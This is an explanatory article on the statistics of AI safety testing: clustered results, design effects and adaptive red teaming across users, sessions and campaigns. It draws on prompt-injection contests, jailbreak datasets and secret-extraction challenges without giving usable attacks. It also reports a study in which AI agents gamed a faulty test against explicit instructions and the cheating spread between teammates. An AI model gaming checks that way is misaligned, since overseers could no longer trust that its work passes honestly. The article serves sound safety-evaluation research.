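# Clustered and adaptive safety testing: statistics for repeated users, sessions and attack campaigns

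## What do the usual safety test statistics assume?

A safety test of an AI system feeds it inputs that might draw out behaviour its developer wants to prevent, and counts how often that behaviour appears. Deliberately searching for such inputs is called red teaming, and its main figure is usually an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a human or machine judge scored as successful. Developers publish these figures when they release a model and use them to argue that one version is safer than another. Any error bar or significance test reported with the figure depends on assumptions about how the data arose. Safety tests often break those assumptions, because thousands of attempts may come from a few hundred people, conversations or attack campaigns, and testers tend to choose each attempt based on the last.

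In an example test, 40 users make 25 attempts each. An attempt is one input to the system and its scored response. Of the 1,000 attempts, 50 succeed, so the observed success rate is 5%. The reliability of that estimate depends on where the 1,000 results came from.

### The rate and its error bar

The 5% is an estimate, and the quantity it is meant to estimate is called the estimand. People often leave the estimand unstated, which causes problems even before anyone considers error bars. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability in some population of attacks. That probability depends on the attackers' goals, the conditions they work under, the criterion for success and the rule for combining several tries into one verdict. Changing any of these changes the estimand, even if the system stays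 the same. The paper gives the example of a published comparison that reported 89% success for a new attack method and 31% for an older one. The two percentages estimate different quantities, because the testers drew 392 responses per goal for the new method and put forward the most promising, but drew only one response per goal for the older method. A goal with a 1% chance of success on one try succeeds at least once in 392 independent tries about 98% of the time.

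Once the estimand is clear, the standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary if somebody ran the whole test again on fresh draws. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide from the AI developer Anthropic, asks the reader to imagine that the questions in a test come at random from an unseen and much larger population of questions. For results that are either success or failure, the standard error is then

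SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ),

where p is the observed rate and n the number of results. In the example this is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or about 0.69 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from about 3.6% to 6.4%. The 95% describes the procedure: over many repetitions of the test, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the estimand.

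Significance tests use the same arithmetic. Suppose the developer states that the true rate is 3%. The interval excludes 3%, so a tester working at the usual 5% level rejects the statement. If the statement is true, the tester has rejected a true hypothesis, which is called a Type I error. Testing at the 5% level should limit the chance of this error to 5%.

All of this assumes that the results are independent and identically distributed. "Identically distributed" means that every attempt is drawn from the same pool by the same procedure, though the inputs in the pool can differ in difficulty. "Independent" means that knowing the outcome of one attempt doesn't help predict the outcome of another. That is hard to believe in the example, because if a user's first ten attempts all succeeded, most people would expect the eleventh to succeed too.

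### How results group together

A cluster is a group of results that share a cause and so tend to resemble each other. Safety testing has clusters at several levels. The smallest unit is the turn, which is one message and the system's reply. A turn is called an attempt if someone scores the reply. A session is a connected series of turns by one user, such as a conversation, and a user may have many sessions. A campaign is a coordinated series of attempts with one goal. One user can run several campaigns, but a campaign can also spread over many sessions or accounts and involve several people, so campaigns do not always fit within a single user.

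The independent unit is the level at which draws can reasonably be treated as unrelated. It might be the user if the users worked alone, or the campaign if they worked together. The same problem arises with automated testers. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, ran groups of eight AI agents that talked to each other and counted each group as one replicate.

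Other groupings cut across the hierarchy of users and sessions. If forty users all work through the same six scenarios, or start from the same prompt template, results from different users resemble each other too. If the developer updates the model halfway through, each version affects every attempt made against it. Attempts scored by the same judge also form a group, because a lenient judge scores all of them leniently.

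A judge's errors can also shift the measured attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge overcounts successes on one system and undercounts them on the other, the expected measured rates are 60% and 46%. Recruiting more users would narrow the error bars but wouldn't correct either rate.

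The level of grouping also determines what a published count can support. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses an example from the model card, a public disclosure document, for Anthropic's Claude 2. Anthropic gave the model 328 prompts, sampled five responses to each, and found four prompts that drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Four out of 328 is a rate per prompt, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, but the card does not report how many of the 1,640 were harmful. On one flagged prompt, the model went wrong in about half of its samples, an example of failures clustering within a prompt.

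### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the correlation between two results from the same cluster. Clustering makes no difference when ρ = 0, and all results within a cluster are the same when ρ = 1. If each user has their own success probability, ρ is also the fraction of a single result's total variance that comes from differences in those probabilities between users.

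For the 40 users, ρ = 0.2 means that personal success rates have a standard deviation of nearly 10 percentage points around their mean of 5%. Since no rate can fall below zero, most users must have rates near zero while a few have much higher ones. If the personal rates follow a beta distribution, a common model for such data, about 26 of the 40 users would have no successes. If all attempts were independent with a 5% chance of success, only about 11 users would have none.

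The effect on the error bar follows from the variance of a sum. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, set out the simplest textbook structure. Every result has variance σ², any two results from the same cluster have covariance ρσ², and results from different clusters have covariance zero. (Covariance measures how far two results move together.) The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs. A cluster of m results contains m variances and m(m − 1) ordered pairs, so

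variance of one cluster's total = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With k independent clusters of equal size, the variance of the grand total is k times this. Dividing by n², where n = km, turns the total into a mean:

variance of the mean = (σ² / n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor σ²/n is the variance if the results are independent. The term in brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies that variance. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent results that would give the same precision.

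Each user in the example contributes 25 variances and 600 ordered pairs of attempts, so even a modest ρ greatly increases the total variance. At ρ = 0.2, the pairs add 120 units of variance to the original 25. The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.2 = 5.8, so the 1,000 attempts give about as much information as 172 independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of √5.8, or about 2.4, and the interval widens to roughly 1.7% to 8.3%, which now includes the developer's 3%.

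| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% interval | Type I error of a "5%" test that ignores clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 3.6% to 6.4% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 294 | 2.5% to 7.5% | about 29% |
| 0.2 | 5.8 | 172 | 1.7% to 8.3% | about 42% |
| 0.5 | 13 | 77 | 0.1% to 9.9% | about 59% |

The last column uses the same normal approximation as the intervals. At ρ = 0.2, a tester who ignores the clusters would reject a true hypothesis about 40% of the time, while believing the rate to be 5%.

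More attempts from the same users improve precision very little, so a substantially more precise estimate requires new users. If the 40 users made 100 attempts each instead of 25, the effective sample size would rise only from 172 to 192, and it would never exceed k/ρ = 200 however many attempts they made.

The formula is an approximation that assumes clusters of equal size. It can also give impossible values. At ρ = 1, the example amounts to two users who always succeed and 38 who never do, and the interval runs from −1.8% to 11.8%, although a rate can't be negative. Kaur, who applies the design effect to families of similar prompts, calls it a first-order heuristic for putting an effective sample size into a binomial formula, and recommends a model that represents the correlation directly when clustering is large enough to matter.

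Within those limits, the formula predicts well. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and treated each problem as a cluster. The median ρ was 0.744, from which the formula predicts intervals 1.99 times as wide as the naive ones. Resampling the data gave a median widening of 2.05 times. With the wider intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models on the leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable.

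Repeated runs of one question are an extreme kind of cluster. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on about 225 items, running each item 30 or 50 times at a setting that makes a model's answers almost deterministic. The median ρ was 0.985, and the 6,338 to 11,200 raw responses per model carried only as much information as 214 to 296 independent ones. Looser clusters have a smaller but still considerable effect. Miller's clustered standard errors were 1.88 times the naive ones on 250 mathematics questions that each appear in ten languages, which by the formula implies a ρ of about 0.28. They were 3.05 times the naive ones on a set of reading questions that share passages. None of these clusters comes from a human attacker, so the 0.2 in the running example is still illustrative.

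The same arithmetic applies to judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges scored 1,000 items, and the average correlation between the errors of any two judges was 0.391. Nine divided by 1 + 8 × 0.391 is 2.18, so the panel provided about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

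### When clusters matter depends on the claim

Abadie and colleagues argue against always clustering standard errors at the highest available level as a precaution. In their account, whether to cluster depends on how the data were sampled or how treatments were assigned, and inspecting the correlations cannot settle it. They simulated a population of ten million units in 100 clusters and drew 1% of the units completely at random, so that every cluster appeared in the sample. The correct standard error for a treatment effect was the ordinary one, 0.004, rather than the clustered one, 0.100.

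For a sampled group of users, the right interval depends on whether the claim extends to users whom nobody tested. If the 40 users stand in for a large public, it does, and the interval of 1.7% to 8.3% applies. If they are the entire staff of a firm that will be the system's only users, and their attempts are a fair sample of what each of them does, then differences between users add no sampling error, because every user has been tested. With ρ = 0.2, the interval for that narrower claim is about 3.8% to 6.2%, slightly tighter than the naive one. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that the naive interval was about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, separates accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions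 and requires a different calculation of uncertainty for each.

### Clustering and adaptation are different problems

In the running example, clustering changed the width of the interval but not the 5% estimate. This is usually the case, but an exception arises when the number of attempts a user makes depends on their results. Suppose one user succeeds 40% of the time and, encouraged, makes 100 attempts, while nine others fail five times each and give up. The success rate per attempt is 28%, but the average user's success rate is 4%. The choice between these two rates then matters far more than the error bar on either.

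Testing is adaptive when earlier results influence the choice of later tests or the decision to stop. Suppose a system fails on 2% of attempts in one scenario and 8% in another. Testers who split their attempts evenly will see a 5% failure rate on average. Testers who notice the weaker scenario and give it nine tenths of their attempts will see 7.4%, though the system hasn't changed. That is the sensible way to find faults, but the 7.4% reflects the testers' strategy as well as the system. Adjusting for a design effect would widen the interval around that figure without changing the figure itself.

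Adaptation also affects how trials should be counted. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each conditioned on the last, has run one trial, because the probes are neither independent nor identically distributed. A second trial requires running the procedure again from the start, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over.

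## Why are results from the same user, session or campaign related?

Two results are related if knowing one of them helps to predict the other. When every result is a success or a failure, the intraclass correlation ρ can be read in exactly these terms. Let p be the overall success rate, and let q be the chance that an attempt succeeds given that another attempt from the same cluster succeeded. Then

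ρ = (q − p) / (1 − p).

For the 40 users with a 5% success rate and ρ = 0.2, q is 24%. If one attempt succeeds, we can expect about a quarter of the same user's other attempts to succeed too.

Several different processes make q larger than p. A person's skill affects all of their attempts equally, a turn's influence on later turns fades as the conversation continues, and a copied attack can link the results of users who never meet.

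### Users bring the same skill and goal to every attempt

An experienced attacker tends to do better than a beginner in every session, and someone who picks an easy goal keeps that advantage for as long as they pursue it. Because these effects persist, the results of a user's first and five-hundredth attempts may be as similar as those of their first two.

A large public competition shows how heavily a dataset can depend on a few people. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest in which 464 participants tried to plant hostile instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working, such as an email or a web page. The dataset has 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes against 13 models. A chat is one try against one model in one scenario, and a submission is a request to have the result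 judged. The published success rates divide successes by chats, so a chat that nobody submitted counts as a failure. The overall rate is about 3.2%, and rates for individual models range from 0.5% to 8.5%.

The 50 most active users account for about 88% of the chats and similar shares of the submissions and successes. When clusters differ in size, the design effect becomes 1 + (M − 1)ρ, where M is the average size of the cluster that a randomly chosen result belongs to. M is smallest, at about 4,200 chats, if the top 50 users split their 88% equally and everyone else splits the remainder equally. The 464 participants are therefore equivalent to at most about 64 equally active ones. At that minimum M, a ρ of only 0.01 would give a design effect of about 43, so the 271,588 chats would provide as much information about attackers in general as roughly 6,300 independent chats.

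Dziemian and colleagues report a success rate of 4.82% for agents that use software tools, with a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval that narrow requires about 90,000 independent attempts. It reasonably describes the attempts made in this contest, but it provides very little information about how much the rate would change with a different group of participants.

Participants also chose their own targets. The organisers hid the models' names, shuffled them for each participant and made the default model effectively random, but people could switch models and scenarios freely. Most models drew between 130 and 160 users, and a model's attack success rate showed no clear relation to how many people attacked it. The organisers interpret this as a sign that the models themselves account for the differences in success rate. The argument has some force, but user counts don't reflect which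 attackers spent the most time on each model. If three of the best attackers had settled on one model, its attack success rate would have risen while its number of users stayed almost the same.

### Each turn of a conversation depends on the turns before it

A language model generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, and the user's next message responds to that reply. So a conversation that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong for a while. Statisticians measure this with the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between one turn and the next. A value of 0 means neighbouring turns have no linear relation, and a value near 1 means each turn is almost a repeat of the last.

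This kind of dependence usually reduces precision less than a shared cause of the same strength, because the correlation weakens as turns get further apart. The table compares two sessions. In one, every pair of turns has a correlation of 0.35. In the other, neighbouring turns have a correlation of 0.35, turns two apart have 0.35², and so on.

| Turns in the session | Independent turns' worth of information, constant correlation | Independent turns' worth of information, fading correlation |
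|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 5.2 |
| 35 | 2.7 | 17 |
| 500 | 2.8 | 241 |

A longer session keeps adding information at about half the normal rate if the correlation between turns fades, but it adds almost nothing after the first few turns if the correlation stays constant.

Real conversations contain both. In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) studied 202 conversations between people and chatbots, with 11,639 turn pairs (a user's message and the reply) in total. The conversations ranged from 5 to 507 turn pairs, with a median of 35. Schessl computed 66 automatic measures for each turn, and their average lag-1 autocorrelations ranged from −0.393 to 0.922. The highest values came from running totals, which include earlier turns by definition. An AI judge also labelled each turn for three kinds of behaviour, including manipulation by the chatbot. The labels' median autocorrelations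 were 0.35, 0.31 and 0.16.

Schessl then tested which measures were associated with which labels. When every turn was treated as independent, 65 of 113 associations were statistically significant, even after a standard adjustment for running many tests. Only 35 of the 65 remained significant at the 5% level in an analysis that allowed for dependence. One measure had a correlation of 0.186 with the manipulation label across 11,395 turn pairs, which would be very strong evidence of an association if the turns were independent. When Schessl resampled whole conversations instead of turns, the p-value was 0.059. Subtracting each conversation's average from both series reduced the correlation to 0.024. Most of the association came from differences between conversations, because those with high values of the measure also tended to have many manipulative turns.

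Correcting only for turn-to-turn persistence would have kept all 65 associations. The 30 failures appeared only when whole conversations were resampled, which also captures lasting differences between conversations. Schessl notes that the comparison doesn't isolate the mechanism, but it suggests that a tester who adjusts only for the link between neighbouring turns can miss much of the problem.

Simulations show how bad the error can get. Schessl generated datasets of the same size with no true association and ran a test at the 5% level that ignored dependence. When both the measure and the label were strongly persistent, the test rejected the true hypothesis in up to 70.6% of datasets. When either of them was independent from turn to turn, it rejected in 4.7% to 5.7%. The reason is that the effective sample size for a correlation depends on the product of the two autocorrelations:

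effective sample size = n × (1 − ρₓρᵧ) / (1 + ρₓρᵧ),

where ρₓ belongs to the measure and ρᵧ to the label. If either is zero, the formula returns n. With 200 turns and autocorrelations of 0.8 and 0.33, it returns about 117, and a correlation of 0.15 goes from a p-value of 0.034 to one of 0.11.

The conversations come from only four users, one of whom supplied 79.1% of the turn pairs, so treating conversations as independent ignores the grouping by user. Without the dominant user, 13 of 40 significant associations survived a slightly different version of the correction, compared with 35 of 67 in the full data. Eight of those 35 changed sign when Schessl left out one of the users. The judge may have added to the persistence in the annotations, because it saw its previous five with each new batch of turns. The 46.2% of associations that failed are not necessarily false, because a stricter test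 also misses some real associations.

### Attackers learn from feedback and copy what works

Participants in the injection contest saw the agent's response to each attempt before deciding whether to submit it. They could refine an attack over many chats and then use the result elsewhere. Attempts late in such a series descend from the earlier ones, and a success often leads to several more. (Learning can also shift the success rate itself, which is a separate problem from its error bar.)

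The totals show some signs of this. Successes against most models grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, but against several models they rose faster for a stretch somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants had found an effective approach by then and were reusing it. Individuals could have improved even where the overall success rate held steady, since beginners may have joined at the same time.

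The organisers also looked for near-copies by converting successful attacks into numerical representations of their meaning, linking those that were very similar, and keeping groups that covered at least three scenarios. The largest group contained 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one user, which had worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Three smaller groups, of 18, 11 and 6 attacks, also came from one user each. The fifth group, with 19 attacks, came from nine users. The organisers warn that such users may have arrived at similar attacks because they were familiar with the same known techniques. Whether they copied each other or drew on the same public knowledge, their results are related, but they would look unrelated in a dataset that records only user names.

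All of these near-copies survived the contest's deduplication. The organisers computed a hash, a short code derived from the text, for every attack and removed attacks with matching hashes if they targeted the same model in the same scenario. Changing a single character changes the hash, so reworded and adapted attacks stay in the data, as does the same text used on a second model. Deduplication would also keep all 500 attacks if one person wrote 500 distinct ones around a single idea, even though they all reflect that person's skill, goals and favourite approach.

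A stricter similarity threshold would catch more near-copies, but someone would have to decide when two attacks count as the same. When Dziemian and colleagues compared strategies, they noted that some participants may have contributed many attempts that followed one strategy. They found no clear way to deduplicate these attempts, so they left the data unchanged. Removing repeats also changes the estimand. After deduplication, an attack that failed 30 times and an attack that failed once each count as one failure, so the rate describes distinct texts instead of attempts. Keeping the repeats and recording which user and parent attack each one came from would preserve more information.

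Copying also makes results from different models related. The organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models. Attacks that had worked on the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded on the others 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. But none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. Two models' attack success rates in such a test partly reflect the same collection of attacks, so drawing a different collection would change both.

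### Repeated samples from one prompt share its difficulty

Repeated runs of one prompt are an extreme kind of cluster, as the earlier benchmark results showed, because they all share the prompt's difficulty.

The reruns in the injection contest give a rough estimate of ρ for real attacks. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the successful attacks succeeded again when the organisers repeated them on the same model. The original success rate on Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.5%. With p = 0.005 and q = 0.5, the formula at the start of this section gives a ρ of about 0.5 between two runs of the same attack. The estimate is rough because the organisers capped the number of attacks from each pairing of model and scenario, so the rerun set is not a random sample of successes, and because it includes only 44 attacks for Opus. A ρ near 0.5 means that 100 runs of one attack provide about as much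 information about attacks in general as two independent attempts.

Tests of ability show a similar pattern. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran AI agents up to 64 times on each question of GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use, and FRAMES, which tests finding and combining facts from several documents. The intraclass correlation between runs of the same question ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA and from 0.496 to 0.735 on FRAMES, depending on the model and difficulty level. These figures are for accuracy, so they can't be assumed to apply to safety failures.

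The lowest intraclass correlation came from GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, where it was right only 6.6% of the time. Its successes there were scattered, so knowing the question helped relatively little in predicting the outcome. Mustahsan and colleagues use the intraclass correlation to measure reliability, and they treat a high value as good because it means that the agent behaves consistently. A high value also means that repeated runs add little information when computing an error bar.

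The same paper shows how much the choice of formula matters. It separates the variance of an average score into two parts:

variance = σ_b² / n + σ_w² / (nT),

where n is the number of questions, T is the number of runs per question, σ_b² is the variance between questions and σ_w² is the variance between runs of one question. More runs shrink only the second part. If the variance between questions is five times the other, a budget of 400 runs gives a standard error 68% lower when it covers 100 questions four times each than when it covers 10 questions 40 times each.

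Elsewhere, however, the paper gives the ordinary standard error for nT independent results. For GPT-4o on 50 FRAMES questions, with 3,200 runs and an accuracy of 38.2%, that formula gives an interval of about ±1.7 percentage points. The paper reports an interval of ±11.8 points, which is about what the formula that separates the variances gives.

A small pilot can also give a misleading estimate of ρ. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, the estimate was 0.428 with two runs per question and 0.304 with 64. The paper's formula treats all variation in the questions' average scores as differences in difficulty, but with only two runs per question, much of that variation is noise.

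### Shared instructions and templates move whole groups of results

Testers usually work from a briefing, a list of goals or a prompt template, and any peculiarity in that text affects everything they produce from it. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) reviews research in which trivial changes of format, such as extra spaces or different punctuation, moved a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. If a thousand questions use the same template, their results all share that template's effect on the model.

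Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated red teamers in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises and rewrote each for three domains of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An AI attacker produced 100 attacks from each version, and they aimed every attack at five models. Of the 22,500 results, 20,812 were usable. The attacker, the method of refining attacks and the judge stayed the same throughout.

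Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The success rate was 15.1% when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they didn't. It was higher for short and long instructions (18.0% and 19.2%) than for medium ones (14.9%). The researchers found the same patterns when they repeated the experiment with a more advanced model as the attacker and as a target.

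These results show more clearly that instructions matter than which of their features matter. The original text determined whether a version had examples and definitions, so other differences between the five original texts could explain the gaps. Clustering also weakens the evidence on length, because length varies only between the 45 versions, each of which supplied over 400 results. The statistical model allowed for shared effects of the original text, the domain and the target but had no term for the individual version, so any effect peculiar to a version would make the reported significance of length too strong. The attackers were AI systems, and people may respond to instructions differently.

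A weak shared influence can still matter if enough results share it. After accounting for the measured features, Feffer and colleagues found that the original texts differed by a standard deviation of 0.144 on the log-odds scale. At a success rate of 17%, that is about 2 percentage points, which gives a ρ of only 0.003. But each original text produced about 4,200 results, so the design effect is about 13. For a claim about instructions in general, the 20,812 results therefore provide less information than 1,600 independent ones would. This probably understates the problem, because it leaves out the differences that the examples and definitions explain. With only five texts, the estimate is also very uncertain.

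If all testers receive the same briefing, the data can't show how much results would vary between briefings, and no formula can fix that. The people running the test can either limit their claim to that briefing or write several and divide them among the testers.

A single sentence in shared instructions can make results related. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests for checking the code was faulty. The instructions forbade code written to pass the faulty test. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated by writing such code. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file that listed each teammate's previous code and whether it had been accepted. In the first round, 133 of 408 agents (33%) cheated. The file was still empty in that round, so teammates' code could not have influenced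 them. In a further experiment, Vaid traced the increase to a sentence, found only in the teams' instructions, that told agents that passing the tests they could see was enough for acceptance. When single agents received that sentence and an empty file, they cheated in 30 of 68 cases (44%).

### Agents that observe each other stop being separate tests

After the first round, the shared file contained the teammates' real submissions, and every agent could open it before submitting again. Vaid presents the experiments as causal evidence that cheating spreads between agents as well as arising on its own. An early instance of cheating can therefore change the outcome for a whole team, and cheating may be widespread in one team and rare in another that was set up the same way. A tester who wants to know how often this happens needs many teams, because even a precise count of the agents who cheat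 in one team is a very poor estimate for the next.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a possibly similar incident outside the laboratory, in which unwanted behaviour seems to have spread through a group of agents. It adds that the strength of the effect is unclear and that the agents may already have been inclined to cheat.

The evidence from identical agents is more mixed. Zheng and colleagues, whose groups of eight agents appeared in the previous section, used copies of one model that differed at most in a private briefing. Some groups discussed how to divide a budget for 30 rounds, and others had no discussion. All the agents answered a ten-item personality questionnaire before and after. The answers of the agents that had talked shifted about 0.9 points more, summed over five traits, although the questionnaire had nothing to do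 with the budget. The difference was about the same size in two unrelated scenarios.

That result shows that interaction changes agents, but not that agents in the same group come to resemble each other. The error bar depends on that resemblance, and eight agents could all change and still vary independently around their new average. The direct evidence is the intraclass correlation within groups, which ranged from −0.079 to 0.129 across four sets of runs. At 0.129, eight agents carry as much information as about four independent ones, while −0.079 gives no sign of positive dependence. Each set had between five and eight groups, so the estimates are too rough to establish whether agents in the same group become more alike.

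In a control condition, agents spent the same number of rounds writing text without a partner. Their answers also shifted, by about 0.7 points more than those of agents that did nothing. The remaining gap between talking and writing alone was about 0.2 points and was not statistically significant in either scenario. Much of the change may therefore come from having a long history, whether or not the agent shares it with a partner. Treating the group as the unit is still safer, because its members have read and answered each other's messages, and if they turn out to be independent, the interval is only wider than necessary.

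### When dependence is weak or negative

Ignoring clustering causes little error when ρ is close to zero and the clusters are small, and none when each cluster contributes one result. If 1,000 unconnected users each make one attempt, the ordinary interval is adequate however much the users differ in skill.

Testing an association between two quantities is also fairly safe if one of them doesn't persist from one utterance to the next. Schessl applied the same correction to three public collections of conversations between people, in which human annotators had labelled each utterance for things like emotion or whether it was a question. The labels had autocorrelations that were near zero or negative. All 23 significant associations in the first collection remained significant after the correction, as did all 11 in the second and 18 of 19 in the third.

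A very strong association stays significant even if its interval doubles in width, so agreement about significance doesn't guarantee that the intervals were the right width. In a fourth collection, of counselling sessions, Schessl calculated intervals for 24 correlations twice, once by resampling utterances and once by resampling whole recordings. Resampling whole recordings widened the intervals by a median factor of 1.725. One interval became very slightly narrower, and another became four times as wide. Five of the 22 intervals that had excluded zero no longer did.

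Dependence can also be negative, meaning that one success makes another from the same cluster less likely. This could happen if a contest rewards only the first success in each scenario and users move on to harder ones after winning. It could also happen if the members of a campaign divide the work so that no two of them try the same thing. The design effect then falls below 1 and the ordinary interval is too wide. For clusters of m results, ρ can't fall below −1/(m − 1), because the variance of a cluster's total can't be negative. For users with 25 attempts each, that limit is about −0.04, and at the limit every user has the same number of successes.

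Small negative estimates often arise by chance, so they are a poor reason to narrow an interval. If the estimate of −0.079 that Zheng and colleagues found in groups of eight were correct, the design effect would be 0.45, and the ordinary interval would be about 1.5 times as wide as it should be. But with so few groups, a true value of zero or more could easily produce that estimate. A tester would want a known reason for the negative dependence, such as a contest rule, before relying on it.

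Comparisons between two systems are a more dependable case. If testers run the same attacks against both, an attack that works on one is more likely to work on the other, and this shared difficulty partly cancels when they subtract one rate from the other:

variance of the difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B.

Suppose the two success rates are 10% and 5%, and the correlation between the systems' results on the same attack is 0.5. An interval for their difference that ignores the pairing is about 38% too wide. Testers who use the same attacks on both systems can detect smaller differences than they could with two separate sets, although each system's rate still depends on the attacks they happened to collect.

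## Should failures be counted per attempt, per session, per user or per campaign?

The right unit depends on the decision the rate will inform. An engineer sizing a filter needs to know how many harmful responses it will face, while a team planning help for distressed users needs to know how many of them there are. The same results can give very different rates per response and per user.

Suppose ten users test a system in sessions of ten attempts each. Eight are casual users with one session each. Two of them succeed once each, and the other six never succeed. The remaining two are skilled users with 16 sessions each. They succeed on 20% of their attempts and at least once in 28 of their 32 sessions. These two are working together on one goal, so the ten users make up nine campaigns.

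If there are k users, and user i makes nᵢ attempts of which sᵢ succeed, then

rate per attempt = Σsᵢ / Σnᵢ

average of user rates = (1/k) × Σ(sᵢ / nᵢ)

share of units with a success = (units with at least one success) / (all units),

where the unit in the last formula can be a session, a user or a campaign.

| Rate | Calculation | Result | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per attempt | 66 of 400 | 16.5% | How much harmful output a filter must handle |
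| Sessions with a success | 30 of 40 | 75% | How often a conversation includes harm |
| Average of user rates | (6 × 0% + 2 × 10% + 2 × 20%) / 10 | 6% | How the system holds up against the average user |
| Users with a success | 4 of 10 | 40% | How many people are affected |
| Campaigns with a success | 3 of 9 | 33% | How many attackers eventually succeed |

All five figures are correct. The share of units with at least one success tends to rise with the number of attempts per unit, so it means little unless the tester also reports that number.

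The number of successful campaigns can also be a poor measure of harm, because one campaign may have many victims. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers who broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customer organisations.

Failures can be counted in units that aren't independent of each other. The engineer can use the rate per attempt, but its error bar has to account for the 400 attempts coming from only nine campaigns.

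### Pooled rates give heavy users more weight

The rate per attempt is also called the pooled rate, because it puts everyone's attempts together before dividing. A user with 160 attempts then has 16 times the weight of a user with ten. In the average of user rates, every user has the same weight. The gap between the two depends on whether active users are also more successful:

pooled rate = average of user rates + Cov(n, r) / n̄,

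where r is a user's own success rate, n is their number of attempts, n̄ is the mean of n, and Cov is the covariance across users. In the example, the covariance is 4.2 and the mean is 40 attempts, so the pooled rate is 10.5 percentage points above the 6% average.

If the two skilled users doubled their attempts and kept succeeding 20% of the time, the pooled rate would rise to 18.1% and the average of user rates would stay at 6%. The pooled rate therefore predicts filter load well only if the mix of users in the test resembles that in deployment. The average of user rates avoids that problem, but it gives equal weight to a user who made a thousand attempts and a user who made one, whose rate can only be 0% or 100%.

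The average of per-user rates can also be higher than the pooled rate. Suppose two users each stop at their first success, one after a single attempt and the other after 50. The pooled rate is 2 out of 51, or 3.9%, but the average of their rates is 51%. Neither figure describes the system well, because the luckier or more skilled user stopped sooner and so made fewer attempts.

Research on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules, often uses another unit, the attacker's goal. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that "attack success rate" sounds like the share of attacks that work, but these papers usually report the share of goals that attackers achieved. The label "Top-1" also has two meanings. Some researchers use it for the share of goals that at least one attack achieves, and others use it for the success rate of the single best attack across all goals.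 If there are three goals and each of three attacks achieves a different one, Top-1 is 100% under the first definition and 33% under the second.

### One red-teaming dataset, rates from 2% to 100%

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 400 days of data from Crucible, a public platform run by the security company Dreadnode. Crucible's users try to break the protections around language models in challenges, many of which involve extracting hidden text. The dataset has 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges.

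| Unit | Successful | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 4,214 | 214,271 | 1.97% |
| User-challenge pair (one user's whole effort on one challenge) | 3,233 | 6,627 | 48.79% |
| User who solved at least one challenge | about 986 | 1,674 | 58.9% |
| Challenge that at least one user solved | 30 | 30 | 100% |

A developer would use the 1.97% figure to estimate how often a single input gets through, and the 48.79% figure, which covers everything a user tried on a challenge, to estimate how often a determined person gets through. If one person extracting the secret is enough to cause the damage, the last row matters most, and it shows that every challenge failed.

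The median number of attempts per user was 18 and the mean was 128, but one user made 37,698. That user made 17.6% of all attempts and so has that share of the weight in the pooled rate, but only 0.06% in an average over users. If none of their attempts succeeded, the pooled rate for everyone else would be 2.39%. The pooled rate from these 1,674 users is no more precise than one from about 32 equally active users, by the same calculation as for the injection contest in the previous section.

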